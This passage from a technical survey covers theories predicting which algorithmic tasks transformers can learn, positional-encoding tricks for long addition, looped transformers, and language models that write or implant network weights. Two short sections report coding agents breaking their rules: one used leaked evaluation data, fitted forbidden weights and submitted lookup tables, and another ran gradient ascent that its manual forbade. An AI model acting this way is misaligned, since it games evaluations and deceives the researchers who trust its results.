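They then ran three tests. In the first, a causal transformer with four layers and width 256 learned each task at input sizes from 8 to 256, with 256 to 65,536 training examples and five random seeds. In the second, they trained on input sizes 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, using three model sizes and nine positional encodings. In the third, five pretrained language models answered from a task description and three solved examples, with reasoning turned off. A task counted as solved if the best run or model scored at least 90%. Scores were scaled so that guessing scored 0, except on a few tasks, where the score was the share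 of fully correct answers.

The table gives the number of correct predictions in each test. The last row, which isn't from the paper, shows a rule that always predicts "hard", for comparison.

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Learning, 19 tasks | Longer inputs, 16 tasks | Language models, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | each head picks one earlier position | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | shallow circuits of and, or and not gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
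| TC⁰ | the same circuits with threshold gates | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | counting over earlier positions | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | machines that exchange messages in a few rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | a fixed amount of information passes from earlier to later tokens | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | hard if flipping one bit often changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | – | 11 | 10 | 15 |

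C-RASP predicted best among the theories that cover all the tasks. In the first test, TC⁰ and MPC did slightly worse than always predicting "hard", and no theory beat that rule for language models. Without reasoning, the language models solved two of the 17 tasks at the largest size. They failed at the majority task, which the small transformers learned.

In the first test, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions across all seven theories were correct, but only 47 of the 83 "easy" ones were. Altabaa and colleagues point out that some "easy" predictions mean only that the theory doesn't rule the task out, with no construction behind them. This seems to explain more of the wrong "easy" predictions than training's failure to find constructions that exist. TC⁰ and MPC each predicted "easy" for 17 tasks, and eight of those predictions were right. C-RASP predicts "easy" only when someone can write a program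 for the task, and six of its seven "easy" predictions were right.

Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO all wrongly predicted that majority would be hard. In the first two, a head can attend to only one position, so the network can't count, and in BAPO the count is too much information to pass on. But the trained transformers had softmax heads, which can average over the whole input, and they learned majority and generalized to longer inputs.

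C-RASP and three other theories correctly predicted failure on parity. Of the four, only the sensitivity theory attributes the failure to training. The others attribute it to the model being unable to express parity.

The grades also show only that training can reach a solution, not that it does so reliably. Sparse parity, where only a few fixed bits matter, counts as easy even though nearly all runs failed at 64 bits or more. On nested brackets of one type with unlimited depth, one seed in one of the 27 configurations generalized to size 256. That network had no positional encodings, the setting where plain C-RASP has a counting program for the task.

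### Retrieval in several hops

Altabaa and colleagues put the most emphasis on a failure in k-hop induction. In one hop, the network finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and returns the token that followed it. In the string atcabc, the current token is the final c, and the earlier c is followed by a, so the answer is a. A second hop starts from that a, finds the earlier a, and returns t.

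C-RASP predicts that the task is hard for any number of hops, while the other applicable theories predict that it is easy. Trained transformers learned one hop at every size, and five of the 27 configurations generalized to longer inputs. They succeeded with two hops only at size 8, and they failed at every size with three. C-RASP's prediction was therefore wrong for one hop and right for two and three.

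The one-hop error depends on the version of the language. Altabaa and colleagues used plain C-RASP, but Huang and colleagues had already shown that the extended version, which can look at the previous position, can express some forms of one-hop induction. Those programs use all earlier occurrences of the current token. If the task requires the most recent occurrence, even the extended language may not be enough, since it can't express which letter came last in the a, b and e example.

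For more hops, known constructions support the more optimistic theories. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky showed in 2024 that a transformer can carry out a message-passing computation of $R$ rounds with a number of layers proportional to $R$. Each hop is one lookup, so the number of layers depends on the number of hops but not on the input length. By a rough count, the four layers in the experiment should have been enough for three hops, with one layer to give each token its predecessor and one for each hop. But training didn't find this construction with up to 65,536 examples.

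Altabaa and colleagues also prove that programs without content-based lookup can need to be much larger. In a family of retrieval tasks whose keys have $m$ bits, one softmax head solves each task with a width proportional to $m$, while every C-RASP program needs a size of at least about $2^m/m$. For 20-bit keys, that is roughly 20 compared with 50,000, ignoring constant factors. This is consistent with earlier proofs that C-RASP and fixed-precision transformers can express the same functions at the same depth, because those proofs put no limit on size.

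### Does program length measure difficulty?

For general-purpose programming languages, the choice of language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, because one language can include an interpreter for the other. RASP-L and C-RASP are too weak to include such an interpreter, so the difference in length can be unlimited. For example, parity has no C-RASP program but has a short one in ALTA, which has loops. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) extends RASP-L so that a program can repeat a step as often as the input requires, and gives programs for parity, addition and copying. Transformers that loop in the same way generalized to longer inputs better than the baselines.

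This suggests that program length is meaningful only if the language matches the network. The language should include loops if the network can loop, and an operation for looking at the previous position if the network has positional encodings. It also has to be fixed before the experiment. Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L to contain what transformers learn easily, so its correct predictions on tasks with known outcomes are weaker evidence than correct predictions on new tasks. They also point out that several lines of a program can fit into one layer, so the number of lines doesn't correspond exactly to the complexity of the network.

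Even within one language, training doesn't always favor the shorter program. The parity networks that Shaw and colleagues trained behaved like the longer of two ALTA programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a small transformer might find a short program by chance, but that a large one with random weights starts out as a chaotic mixture of many computations. If so, a short program isn't necessarily easy to learn.

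Whether the language contains any program for the task has predicted results better than the program's line count. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive known account of length generalization. It also reports that, for C-RASP in general, no algorithm can compute how long the training inputs must be before generalization sets in. For a version with finite precision, the known bound on that length is exponential. Zhou and colleagues' measure is also hard to compute, since finding the shortest RASP-L program is probably intractable.

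## Input formats and positional encodings taken from constructions

No one has found a RASP-L program that adds two numbers of any length, and transformers trained on plain sums fail on longer ones. In each column, long addition needs two digits and the carry from the column to the right. A feed-forward layer can add the digits, and the carry can be inferred from the digit already written for the previous column, as in Ganesan's five-parameter network. The obstacle to writing such a program is finding the two digits. Researchers have therefore put the information needed to find them into the input or the positional encoding and trained the network again.

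### Why the partner digit is hard to find

Papailiopoulos lists three capabilities that addition requires: aligning digits, adding the digits in each column, and passing on carries. Alignment is easy in a ten-digit sum padded with zeros, because a digit's partner is always 11 positions away. Many of AdderBoard's hand-set networks rely on this and use fixed encodings that repeat every 11 or 19 positions. For numbers with $n$ digits the distance is $n+1$, so training on short sums doesn't cover the distances in long ones. RASP-L doesn't allow the arithmetic on positions that would compute this distance. Searching for the partner by content doesn't work either, because there are only ten digits and they repeat.

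In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on how accurately a one-layer transformer can add without positional encoding. Its first output digit can depend only on which tokens occur in the problem, so it must give the same digit for 57+48 and 54+78. If it writes the units digit first, the correct digits are 5 and 2. They calculate that no such network can get more than 6.2% of three-digit sums completely right, or 0.13% of five-digit sums.

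### Reversed digits, index hints and shared position numbers

The simplest change is to write the digits of a sum in reverse order. In normal order, the first digit can depend on the last column, since 499+500 is 999 but 499+501 is 1000. A network that starts with the units digit needs only one column and one carry at a time. Nayoung Lee and colleagues found that reversing the answer improved accuracy and reduced the number of training examples needed. Reversal doesn't mark which digits belong to the same column, though, and their transformers still learned to add numbers only up to the length seen in training.

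Zhou and colleagues, who proposed RASP-L, marked each column of an addition problem with a letter called an index hint, so 57+48=105 becomes a0b5c7+a0b4c8=a1b0c5. To find the tens digits, the network can look for earlier b's and read the digit after each. RASP-L allows this kind of lookup, which also makes it easy to copy a string of distinct tokens. But hints double the length of the sequence, which can quadruple training time and memory, and the network has to write the letters in the answer as well as the digits.

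The same information can go into the positional encoding instead. *Position Coupling* gives the same position number to digits with the same place value, in both operands and in the answer. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) independently proposed nearly the same idea, called Abacus embeddings. They write all numbers backwards and count each digit's position from the start of its own number. The table shows the position numbers for 57+48=105 under each scheme.

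| Scheme | Tokens | Position numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 7 + 4 8 = 1 0 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 |
| Reversed answer | 5 7 + 4 8 = 5 0 1 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 |
| Index hints | a 0 b 5 c 7 + a 0 b 4 c 8 = a 1 b 0 c 5 | 1 to 20 |
| Abacus | 7 5 + 8 4 = 5 0 1 | 1 2 0 1 2 0 1 2 3 |
| Position coupling | 5 7 + 4 8 = 5 0 1 | 2 3 4 2 3 4 3 2 1 |

Under position coupling, both units digits and the units digit of the answer have the number 3. Abacus gives them the number 1.

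Each position number has its own learned vector, and training only on short sums would leave the vectors for high numbers untrained. Both groups therefore start the count at a random number during training and at a fixed one during testing. McLeish and colleagues draw the starting number from 1 to 100. With 20-digit operands, training then covers numbers up to about 120, and they acknowledge that the method can't go beyond that range. A long test sum within this range has more columns than the training sums, but all its position vectors have already been trained.

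### A one-layer adder

Cho and colleagues also set the weights of a one-layer, two-head transformer by hand, using these position numbers. Each position number has a code with $P$ entries of 1 or $-1$, taken from its binary digits. The dot product of two codes is $P$ if they are equal and at most $P-2$ if they differ. Each token stores the code of its own position number and the code of the next higher one. The residual stream has $2P+17$ dimensions, including space for digits and intermediate results, and the network can add operands of up to $2^P-2$ digits. For example, 33 dimensions are enough for operands of 254 digits.

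The first head finds the digits of the next column. It compares the current token's own code with the higher code stored at other tokens, so a token numbered 3 attends to tokens numbered 2. The second head compares own codes with own codes and collects the three digits of the current column, namely the operand digits $a$ and $b$ and the answer digit $c$ that the network has just written. From their sum the feed-forward layer obtains $a+b-c$ and reads the carry from it, as Ganesan's network does. For 57+48, the steps are:

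| Current token | Position number | Head 1, next column | Head 2, $a+b-c$ | Carry | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| = | 4 | 7 + 8 = 15 | 0 | no | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 7 + 8 − 5 = 10 | yes | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | no digits, 0 | 5 + 4 − 0 = 9 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | stop |

An averaging head must attend to a known number of tokens to turn its average back into a sum. Both heads therefore also attend to a marker at the start of the sequence, which has the value 0. The first head then averages over three tokens and its value matrix multiplies by 3, while the second averages over four and multiplies by 4. The marker also signals when to stop, because it receives half of the second head's attention at the last token of the answer, compared with a quarter or a third at earlier steps.

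To keep the softmax error below 0.1, Cho and colleagues multiply the scores by at least $\tfrac12\ln N+3$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. This minimum is only about 6.2 for two 200-digit numbers. Earlier constructions that locate a position by comparing fractions need multipliers many orders of magnitude larger.

To see whether training finds the same method, they trained a network of this shape on sums of up to five digits and averaged its attention over 10,000 six-digit sums. One head attended to the two digits of the next column, and the other to the three digits of the current one. This is a closer match than Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav found for most of their RASP programs. With two heads, one layer and position numbers that point directly at the right digits, a network probably has few other ways to add. The comparison covers only attention, so it doesn't test whether the feed-forward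 layer computes $a+b-c$.

### How far the trained adders reach

Cho and colleagues trained one-layer networks with four heads on sums of different maximum lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, and a length as solved if the median accuracy over eight runs was above 95%.

| Longest training sum | Longest solved sum |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
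| 30 digits | 200 digits, the longest tested |

Networks trained on sums of up to 160 digits also did well on 500-digit sums. In the researchers' own implementation of index hints, six-layer networks trained on 30 digits solved sums of at most 50 digits and failed completely at 70 and above. A one-layer network with hints didn't learn the training sums. A network has to connect each digit with the letter in front of it before it can use the letter, which may explain why hints need more depth.

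The network trained only on short sums, but in each run Cho and colleagues kept the version with the lowest loss on 200-digit additions. Without long sums to check against, a user might have kept a worse version.

McLeish and colleagues trained 16-layer networks for a day each on one graphics card, using sums of up to 20 digits. They tested every combination of operand lengths up to 100 digits and averaged the results over three runs. On sums longer than those in training, a standard architecture with Abacus embeddings got 92.9% of the answers completely right. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when they also fed the original input into every layer and ran a block of eight layers twice. They report success up to 120 digits, six times the training length, compared with 2.5 times for the best earlier method.

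That earlier method, by Yongchao Zhou and colleagues, combined index hints with better positional encodings. After training on sums of up to 40 digits, its best run got at least 98% of 100-digit sums right. Runs with other random seeds got 0% of 90-digit sums right. With shared position numbers, good results no longer depended on the seed. This consistency is stronger evidence that training finds the intended method than one very long correct sum would be.

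With position coupling, networks of one to five layers performed about equally well, and a six-layer network did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect that the six-layer network learns a shortcut that works only at the training lengths. One-layer networks did best with zero-padding and reversed digits, while six-layer networks did better than small ones when the digits were in normal order. If the input already makes the right algorithm simple, extra capacity may only let the network learn a wrong algorithm.

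Position coupling also works for copying strings with repeated digits, which RASP-L could not express. Networks trained with it to copy or reverse strings of up to 40 digits, with repeats allowed, were almost perfect at 300 digits. For multiplying a long number by a two-digit number, the hand-set network has two layers and ten heads. Trained networks with one layer failed even on the training lengths, while those with two or more layers succeeded and also worked on longer numbers. The hand-set network had the smallest depth that worked in training, although Cho and colleagues haven't proved that one layer is too few.

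### Scratchpads that keep each step small

A positional encoding can't help if the answer depends on the whole input at once, as it does in parity. A scratchpad can hold the running parity after every bit, so the scratchpad for 0101 is 0110. To write the next digit, the network needs only the last digit it wrote and the next input bit.

The network still has to find the next input bit. In a string of zeros and ones it can't do so by content, for the same reason that RASP-L has no program for copying such a string. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, gave each input bit and the corresponding digit of the scratchpad the same number:

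| Tokens | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | = | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position numbers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The next bit the network must use always has a number one higher than the current token's. Without a scratchpad, accuracy fell to chance at lengths slightly beyond the training range, whatever the positional encoding. With a scratchpad and either no positional encoding or a learned relative one called FIRE, the network maintained its accuracy up to 35 bits. With the scratchpad and shared numbers, accuracy was nearly perfect up to 100 bits.

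The format has to match the program. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a badly chosen scratchpad made it harder to find the most frequent token. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* cites experiments by Lee and colleagues in which networks that used scratchpads for addition did not succeed on longer sums. Turing Programs, scratchpads that spell out a Turing machine's steps, can describe any algorithm. But if each step copies the tape, and the tape uses only a few symbols, the network again has to find its place among repeated symbols, so it still needs suitable positional encodings.

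For sums of many numbers, Cho and colleagues write down the running total after each number. Each total then requires adding only two numbers, however many there are in the sum. The network has to know which column to read and also which number, so every token has two position numbers. For 57+48+96=201, with the totals reversed, these are:

| Tokens | 057 | + | 048 | + | 096 | = | 000 | > | 750 | > | 501 | > | 102 |
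|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 432 | 1 | 432 | 1 | 432 | 1 | 234 | 1 | 234 | 1 | 234 | 1 | 234 |
| Place in the list | 111 | 1 | 222 | 2 | 333 | 1 | 111 | 2 | 222 | 3 | 333 | 4 | 444 |

To write the total 501 (105 backwards), the network adds the operand 048 to the previous total 750 (57 backwards). Both have a 2 in the bottom row, so the network can find them in the same way.

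A six-layer network with about 63 million parameters, trained with a scratchpad on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, had a median accuracy of at least 90% on sums of up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits each. Networks with the same scratchpad but no positional encoding, or with the FIRE encoding, already failed completely at 13 numbers of 13 digits. A network with one layer, four heads and weights set by hand can also do the task, and the maximum lengths of the numbers and lists it can handle grow exponentially with its width.

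Multiplication needs a third set of position numbers. With it, networks trained on factors of up to 10 digits multiplied 20-digit by 15-digit numbers with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%.

### Looping as often as the input requires

A network can also keep the intermediate results inside and run the same layers more often for longer inputs, as in the loop programs from *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*. For inputs of length $n$, parity takes $n$ passes, each of which shifts the input by one position and combines it with the running answer by exclusive-or. Binary addition takes $n+1$ passes. Each pass adds the two rows without carrying, then writes the carries one place further left as the new second row. For 3+5, or 011+101:

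| After pass | Partial sum | Carries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the two numbers) | 0011 | 0101 |
| 1 | 0110 | 0010 |
| 2 | 0100 | 0100 |
| 3 | 0000 | 1000 |
| 4 | 1000 | 0000 |

XOR gives the partial sum, and AND gives the carries. In a decoder, information can only move to the right, so the program shifts the partial sum right instead of shifting the carries left.

Fan and colleagues train the network without positional encodings. It receives questions, answers and the number of passes for each length, but no intermediate results. They argue that this is enough because examples of different lengths constrain the same layers, which must produce a correct three-digit sum after four passes and a correct four-digit sum after five. For longer inputs, the network can run for the known number of passes, or it can try many and keep the output with the highest confidence.

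The number of passes is part of the algorithm, and how to set it is still an active research topic. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) proposes that the model learn when to stop. It trains the model on binary sums shorter than 20 digits and tests it on 20 to 60 digits. It describes plain transformers as still struggling with longer sums unless they get index hints.

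Recurrence doesn't guarantee success on longer sums. In October 2026, *Recurrent Looped Transformer* reported results for networks trained on sums of one to eight digits. At nine digits, one of the paper's new networks got 68% of the answer tokens right and an ordinary transformer got 59%, even though both received the correct earlier digits at every step. If errors were independent, 68% accuracy per token would make about 2% of ten-digit answers completely right. At 32 digits, all models averaged between 15% and 17%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing digits at random.

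*Rational Transductors* (2026) takes a more specialized approach, turning positional encodings off and adding to the transformer a state that the network updates at each step through learned transition matrices. Tracking the carry in long addition takes only two states, 0 and 1. The carry becomes 1 when two digits add up to more than 9, becomes 0 when they add up to less than 9, and stays the same when they add up to exactly 9. The trained network added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. It adds digit by digit, which suggests that the two digits of each column arrive together. If so, the input format already aligns the numbers. The added state can hold the carry, and training only has to find the three rules for updating it.

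### How much of the solution is in the input

Position coupling gives digits in the same column the same position number, so ordinary code outside the network matches the digits, which is part of the addition. A transformer that succeeds with these shared numbers has learned to add digits and handle carries. AdderBoard permits custom positional encodings but forbids code that pairs digits by hand while the network generates its answer. Position coupling comes close to breaking this rule, because a program has to work out from the operands which number each answer digit gets.

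Standard transformers with ordinary positional encodings did not learn to add long numbers well, even when trained on several million sums with reversed digits. When McLeish and colleagues changed only the positional encoding, the same kind of network learned. This supports their hypothesis that aligning the digits is a bigger obstacle than the addition itself. A failed training run on plain sums would not have shown whether alignment or addition was the obstacle.

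The encodings are also specific to the task. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* describes them as lacking "potential generality". Cho and colleagues had to design new numbering rules for each task, including separate row and column numbers for a task based on the game Minesweeper. On that task, networks trained on boards 5 to 9 cells wide were correct on more than 98% of boards at widths up to 12 and almost 90% at width 14. In *Position Coupling*, Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks with an explicit, known structure and leave tasks with hidden structure, such as ordinary language, to later work.

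Sorting shows how narrowly an encoding can help. McLeish and colleagues trained eight-layer networks to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits, then tested longer numbers and longer lists:

| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3% | 68.6% | 67.3% |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4% | 9.7% | 21.1% |
| Both longer, 30 by 30 | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

Abacus embeddings encode each digit's position within its number, and they helped with longer numbers. But they don't encode a number's position in the list, and they did worse than FIRE on longer lists.

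In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues in October 2026, the positional encoding needed to succeed on longer inputs depended on the task, and none of the seven theories they tested explains this. A general-purpose model would therefore have to combine several encodings or learn which one to use. Abacus embeddings apply only to digits, so they can be added to the encodings that language models already have, and combining them with rotary encodings or FIRE improved addition of longer numbers. However, McLeish and colleagues did not train on natural language, so their experiments don't show whether the combination would help or harm a model that mostly processes text. The combination is also less useful for arithmetic in a language model that can run code, since the model can use a program to add 100-digit numbers.

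## Training onward from hand-set weights and placing them in trained models

Position coupling and index hints put part of an algorithm into the input, but training still starts from random weights. Researchers can also start training from hand-set weights, as Towell and Shavlik did with KBANN, or add hand-set weights to a trained network. Both became much easier to try in 2026, when language models began to write weights on request.

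### Language models as authors of weights

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could write a working neural network in a single reply. Astra had no tools, so it couldn't run code, train the network or test a draft. In what they call weight-space programming, a language model writes or edits another network's weights directly, without gradient training. One of Astra's networks has 20,486 weights and plays a miniature version of the Atari game Breakout. It scored 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same shape that they had trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

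Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment in a three-day sprint, described in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The team also asked Astra for networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, and these averaged 515. Astra's network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra was not copying a network from its training data. The PPO score of 25 is probably a weak baseline, since other researchers report about 679 for a tuned PPO on this game, although their scoring may differ.

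Astra seems to devise a strategy first and then encode it. In the MIT post's Breakout network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and those leading into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000. In a network trained with PPO, nearly all weights are nonzero, with a median size of 0.08 and a maximum below 9. When Goworek and colleagues asked the models to write the same strategy as a Python program, every model's program scored higher than its network.

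They then chose handwritten digit recognition, a task with no obvious program to encode. Astra wrote three classifiers without access to any images, and these got 50% of the test images right on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82% right, and a trained network of the same shape as Astra's gets 97%.

The game and digit networks are small and fully connected, with no attention. Chandan Singh had a coding agent set every weight of small transformers for ten algorithmic tasks. Lehmann (2026) reports in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* that Singh also documented leaked evaluation data, weights that the agent had fitted even though the rules forbade it, and solutions that were just lookup tables. Singh and colleagues later had models write transformers that classify text. Lehmann rebuilt 21 of them and found that 99% of the parameters were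 exactly zero and 95% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two.

When language models can choose the architecture, they may not choose a transformer. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten example questions and asked it for a model that answers four-choice science questions. The weights it wrote for a two-layer transformer got 36% of answers right, compared with 25% for guessing. When Claude could design the model, it built a sparse table with one fact per row and a fixed lookup procedure. The table scored 51%, and 54% after revision. Two other language models also designed tables. Claude could trace a wrong answer to one row and rewrite that row, and deleting a row changed only about one of the 3,530 answers. The table's scores are above the 30% of a two-layer transformer trained from scratch on 3,358 questions, but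 far below the 82% of a small pretrained language model after fine-tuning.

### A test on twenty unpublished games

Lehmann wanted to know whether written weights have any advantage over a program or learned weights. He used 20 unpublished games played on a 64-by-64 grid of colours. Nine language models received each game's source code, but not its solver or the levels reserved for testing. They had to write one network per game without training, fitting or searching for weights. They could then revise each network up to three times, based on its results on the levels they had seen.

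In the main comparison, the writers set the weights of a fixed convolutional network with 57,289 parameters that repeats one block 128 times per move. They could also design their own networks from convolutions, pooling, products, loops and similar operations, but none of the networks, including the fixed one, is a transformer.

| Player | What its maker had | Held-out episodes solved |
|---|---|---|
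| Fixed network, Astra's weights | source code | 56% |
| Fixed network, best learned weights | levels shown to the writers | 11% |
| Fixed network, trained on the test levels too | all levels | 90% |
| Astra's own designs, Astra's weights | source code | 90% |
| Astra's own designs, trained from random weights | levels shown to the writers | 1% |
| Python programs by the four strongest writers | source code | 97–100% |

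The fixed network can represent good solutions, since it reaches 90% when trained on the test levels. Of the learners trained only on the writers' levels, the best imitated a planner and solved 95% of the starting positions it had trained on. When familiar levels were drawn in a new style, its success fell from 92% to 13%, while Astra's networks lost one point.

The comparison mostly reflects a difference in information. The writers could read the rules, including how the game draws its objects, while the learners had 15 to 30 starting positions per game plus variations of them. The comparison doesn't show that writing weights is better than learning them from the same information.

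The same knowledge worked better as a Python program than as network weights, and the gap widened as the games got harder. The four strongest writers' weights for the fixed network solved 89% of episodes in easy games, 40% in medium ones, 27% in hard ones and none in the hardest game, while their programs solved at least 96% at every level. A network solved at least half of a game's episodes only if the same writer's Python program did too, so understanding the rules well enough to program them seems to be necessary but not sufficient for setting weights that work.

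Custom-designed networks came closer to matching the programs, but they are nearly programs themselves. 93% of their parameters are zero, and they compute "not $x$" as $1-\min(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),1)$ and "and" as a product. Programs with the same limits on loops and computation still solved 91% of episodes, while the networks solved 79%. The networks also take about 36 milliseconds per move on one processor thread, while a Python player takes 0.8 milliseconds.

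### Why further training breaks written weights

One potential advantage of a network over a Python program is that training could improve it. Lehmann tested this by continuing to train written networks with PPO on six of the games. After a single update, success on held-out levels fell from 61% to 2% for Astra's networks and from 59% to 1% for those of GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model. Success had not recovered after 300,000 steps of play.

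PPO might have been learning a bad strategy, so Lehmann also added random noise to the weights. He scaled the noise to each weight matrix's root mean square, a measure of its typical entry. The table gives held-out success for 18 networks of each type:

| Networks and change | No noise | Noise of $10^{-7}$ | Noise of $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network, all weights | 51% | 31% | 5% |
| Fixed network, nonzero weights only | 51% | 45% | 8% |
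| Writers' own designs, all weights | 95% | 72% | 44% |

Two PPO updates changed the fixed network's weights by about $10^{-4}$ of their overall size and reduced its success rate to 4%. Random changes of the same size reduced it to 6%. The size of the update is therefore enough to explain the damage, regardless of its direction.

Large weights are one reason for this sensitivity. If two terms of 1,000 must cancel, a 0.1% change in one leaves a remainder of 1, which may be as large as the signal the unit should detect. Changes to weights of exactly zero matter too, as the second row of the table shows. The fixed network repeats one block 128 times, for example to spread a region across the board. If a value that should be zero becomes $10^{-7}$ and each repetition doubles it, it exceeds 1 after 24 repetitions. Even the lower-precision arithmetic that graphics cards use to speed up convolutions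 changed some decisions in 11 of 60 written networks.

Training also needs nonzero slopes, and hand-set units often have none. KBANN's rule with a weight of 4 has an activation of 0.88 when all its conditions hold, and its slope there is about 0.1. If all its weights and its threshold were 250 times larger, the unit would be a nearly perfect switch, but its slope would be about $10^{-217}$. The expression for "not $x$" has a slope only when $x$ is strictly between 0 and 1, which never happens in a design that uses whole numbers. In nine of Astra's 20 designs, at least 99% of the weights had no gradient when training started from random values, because a clamp early in the network was inactive everywhere. This helps explain why these designs reached only 1% after training.

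When Lehmann asked for weights that tolerate noise of $10^{-3}$, Astra's and Sol's networks kept most of their success at that noise level. But one PPO update cut their success rates from 62% to 7% and from 44% to 5%. The update was 10 to 100 times larger relative to the weights than it had been for the earlier networks. Optimizers such as Adam move weights by similar amounts whatever their size, so a network without very large weights probably changes more in relative terms.

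Gentler training did less harm, but success still fell from about 50%. It ended at 8 to 10% when only the nonzero weights could change and a penalty kept the strategy close to the original, and at 22 to 25% with very small plain gradient steps. No combination of game, writer, training method and reward beat both the written network and PPO from ordinary random weights.

These results concern PPO on games that mostly reward only a finished level, and they rest mainly on three or four games. Lehmann did not try supervised fine-tuning, which Towell and Shavlik used to train KBANN after setting its initial weights from rules. KBANN's success suggests that hand-set weights can be a good starting point if they are moderate in size and the units still respond to small changes.

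### Adding circuits to a pretrained language model

Putting a construction into a trained model avoids some of this difficulty because the construction can stay fixed, but it must not disturb the rest of the model. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) describes Tracr-Injection, a 2025 method, as combining training by imitation with a projection that removes some directions from the residual stream. Newer methods do not use training.

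Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had the coding agent Claude Code add attention heads and feed-forward units to existing layers of small language models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. The agent could run the model only 50 times, with up to 512 prompts each time. In almost every implant, a gate multiplies the output of each group of added components by a number computed from the residual stream. ReLU and step functions make this number exactly zero unless the prompt has a particular format. The flat regions of these functions make hand-set units hard to train, but here they keep the added components from affecting the model's output on other prompts.

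One of the addition implants has 330 units and 90 heads in six layers. It responds to the prompt "What is a + b? Reply with only the final number." One head checks that the word "Reply" is in its expected position. Other heads find the lengths of the numbers and fetch the two digits of the current column. The next layers compute the carry from a window of columns to the right. The last layer raises the score of the correct next digit.

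The agent could run the model on sums of at most 12 digits. All ten official sessions produced implants that got every test sum right, up to 30 digits. In the larger Qwen model, LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a model's weights, got 91.5% of sums right up to 12 digits, 13% from 13 to 20 digits and 0% for longer sums. For multiplication, the agent could run the model on factors of up to 6 digits, and the implants solved every test problem with factors of 13 to 20 digits. LoRA solved less than 1% of those. The agent never saw the longer problems, but it could request an accuracy score on a validation set that included them, and in two sessions it revised an implant after a poor score.

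As on AdderBoard, perfect scores on random sums are weak evidence that a model handles long carries correctly. The agent reported that an implant may fail if a carry has to pass through 5 to 8 columns in a row. By a rough count, the 3,000 random sums in the test together contain on average only about 0.3 runs of five such columns.

Rivadeneira Quintero also combined modules for six reasoning tasks, such as tracking objects that people swap, in one Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. This raised the model's score on the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark from 19.95 to 41.05, compared with roughly 35 for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The model did not improve outside the six tasks. On about a million tokens of Wikipedia text, it gave exactly the same next-token probabilities as the original at the same numerical precision, and it gave the same answers on 15,845 questions from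 other benchmarks.

For multiplication and two types of reasoning task, the agent had a manual that recorded designs from earlier sessions. For two other task types, the manual described only what to compute, so the agent had to design the circuit. Of 50 sessions on multiplication and reasoning, five ran out of time without a result. Of the 45 finished modules, four had small side effects, and some lost accuracy when the test used different wording. In 21 of 55 sessions, the agent set some design constants by numerical search. In 13 of these it used gradient ascent, which the manual forbade. None of the searches used the answers to task examples.

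### Normalization and room in the residual stream

Sah compiled circuits for adding, subtracting and multiplying numbers of up to six digits into two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Tracr's output doesn't fit such models directly because it leaves out normalization and uses bias terms and absolute positions. Many recent models normalize the residual stream before every step, have no bias terms and encode positions by rotation. A pretrained model also uses every direction of its residual stream, so removing a few to make room for a circuit loses information.

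He therefore widens the stream. In one host, the compiler adds 1,140 dimensions for the circuit to the original 2,560. The hosts normalize each vector by dividing it by its root mean square. If the extra entries are zero, they lower this root mean square and make the host's normalized values 1.2 times too large. Multiplying these values by $\sqrt{2560/3700}\approx0.83$ restores them.

The host also affects the circuit, because the host's values determine how much normalization shrinks the circuit's numbers. Sah stores a reference value of 1 next to each number. If normalization multiplies a stored 7 and its reference by 0.02, they become 0.14 and 0.02, and the ratio is still 7. The layer-norm hash of Yang and colleagues removes an unknown factor in a similar way. To compute the ratio without bias terms, Sah adds up many gated units whose scales grow exponentially, so a change in the common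 factor mostly changes which units contribute to the sum.

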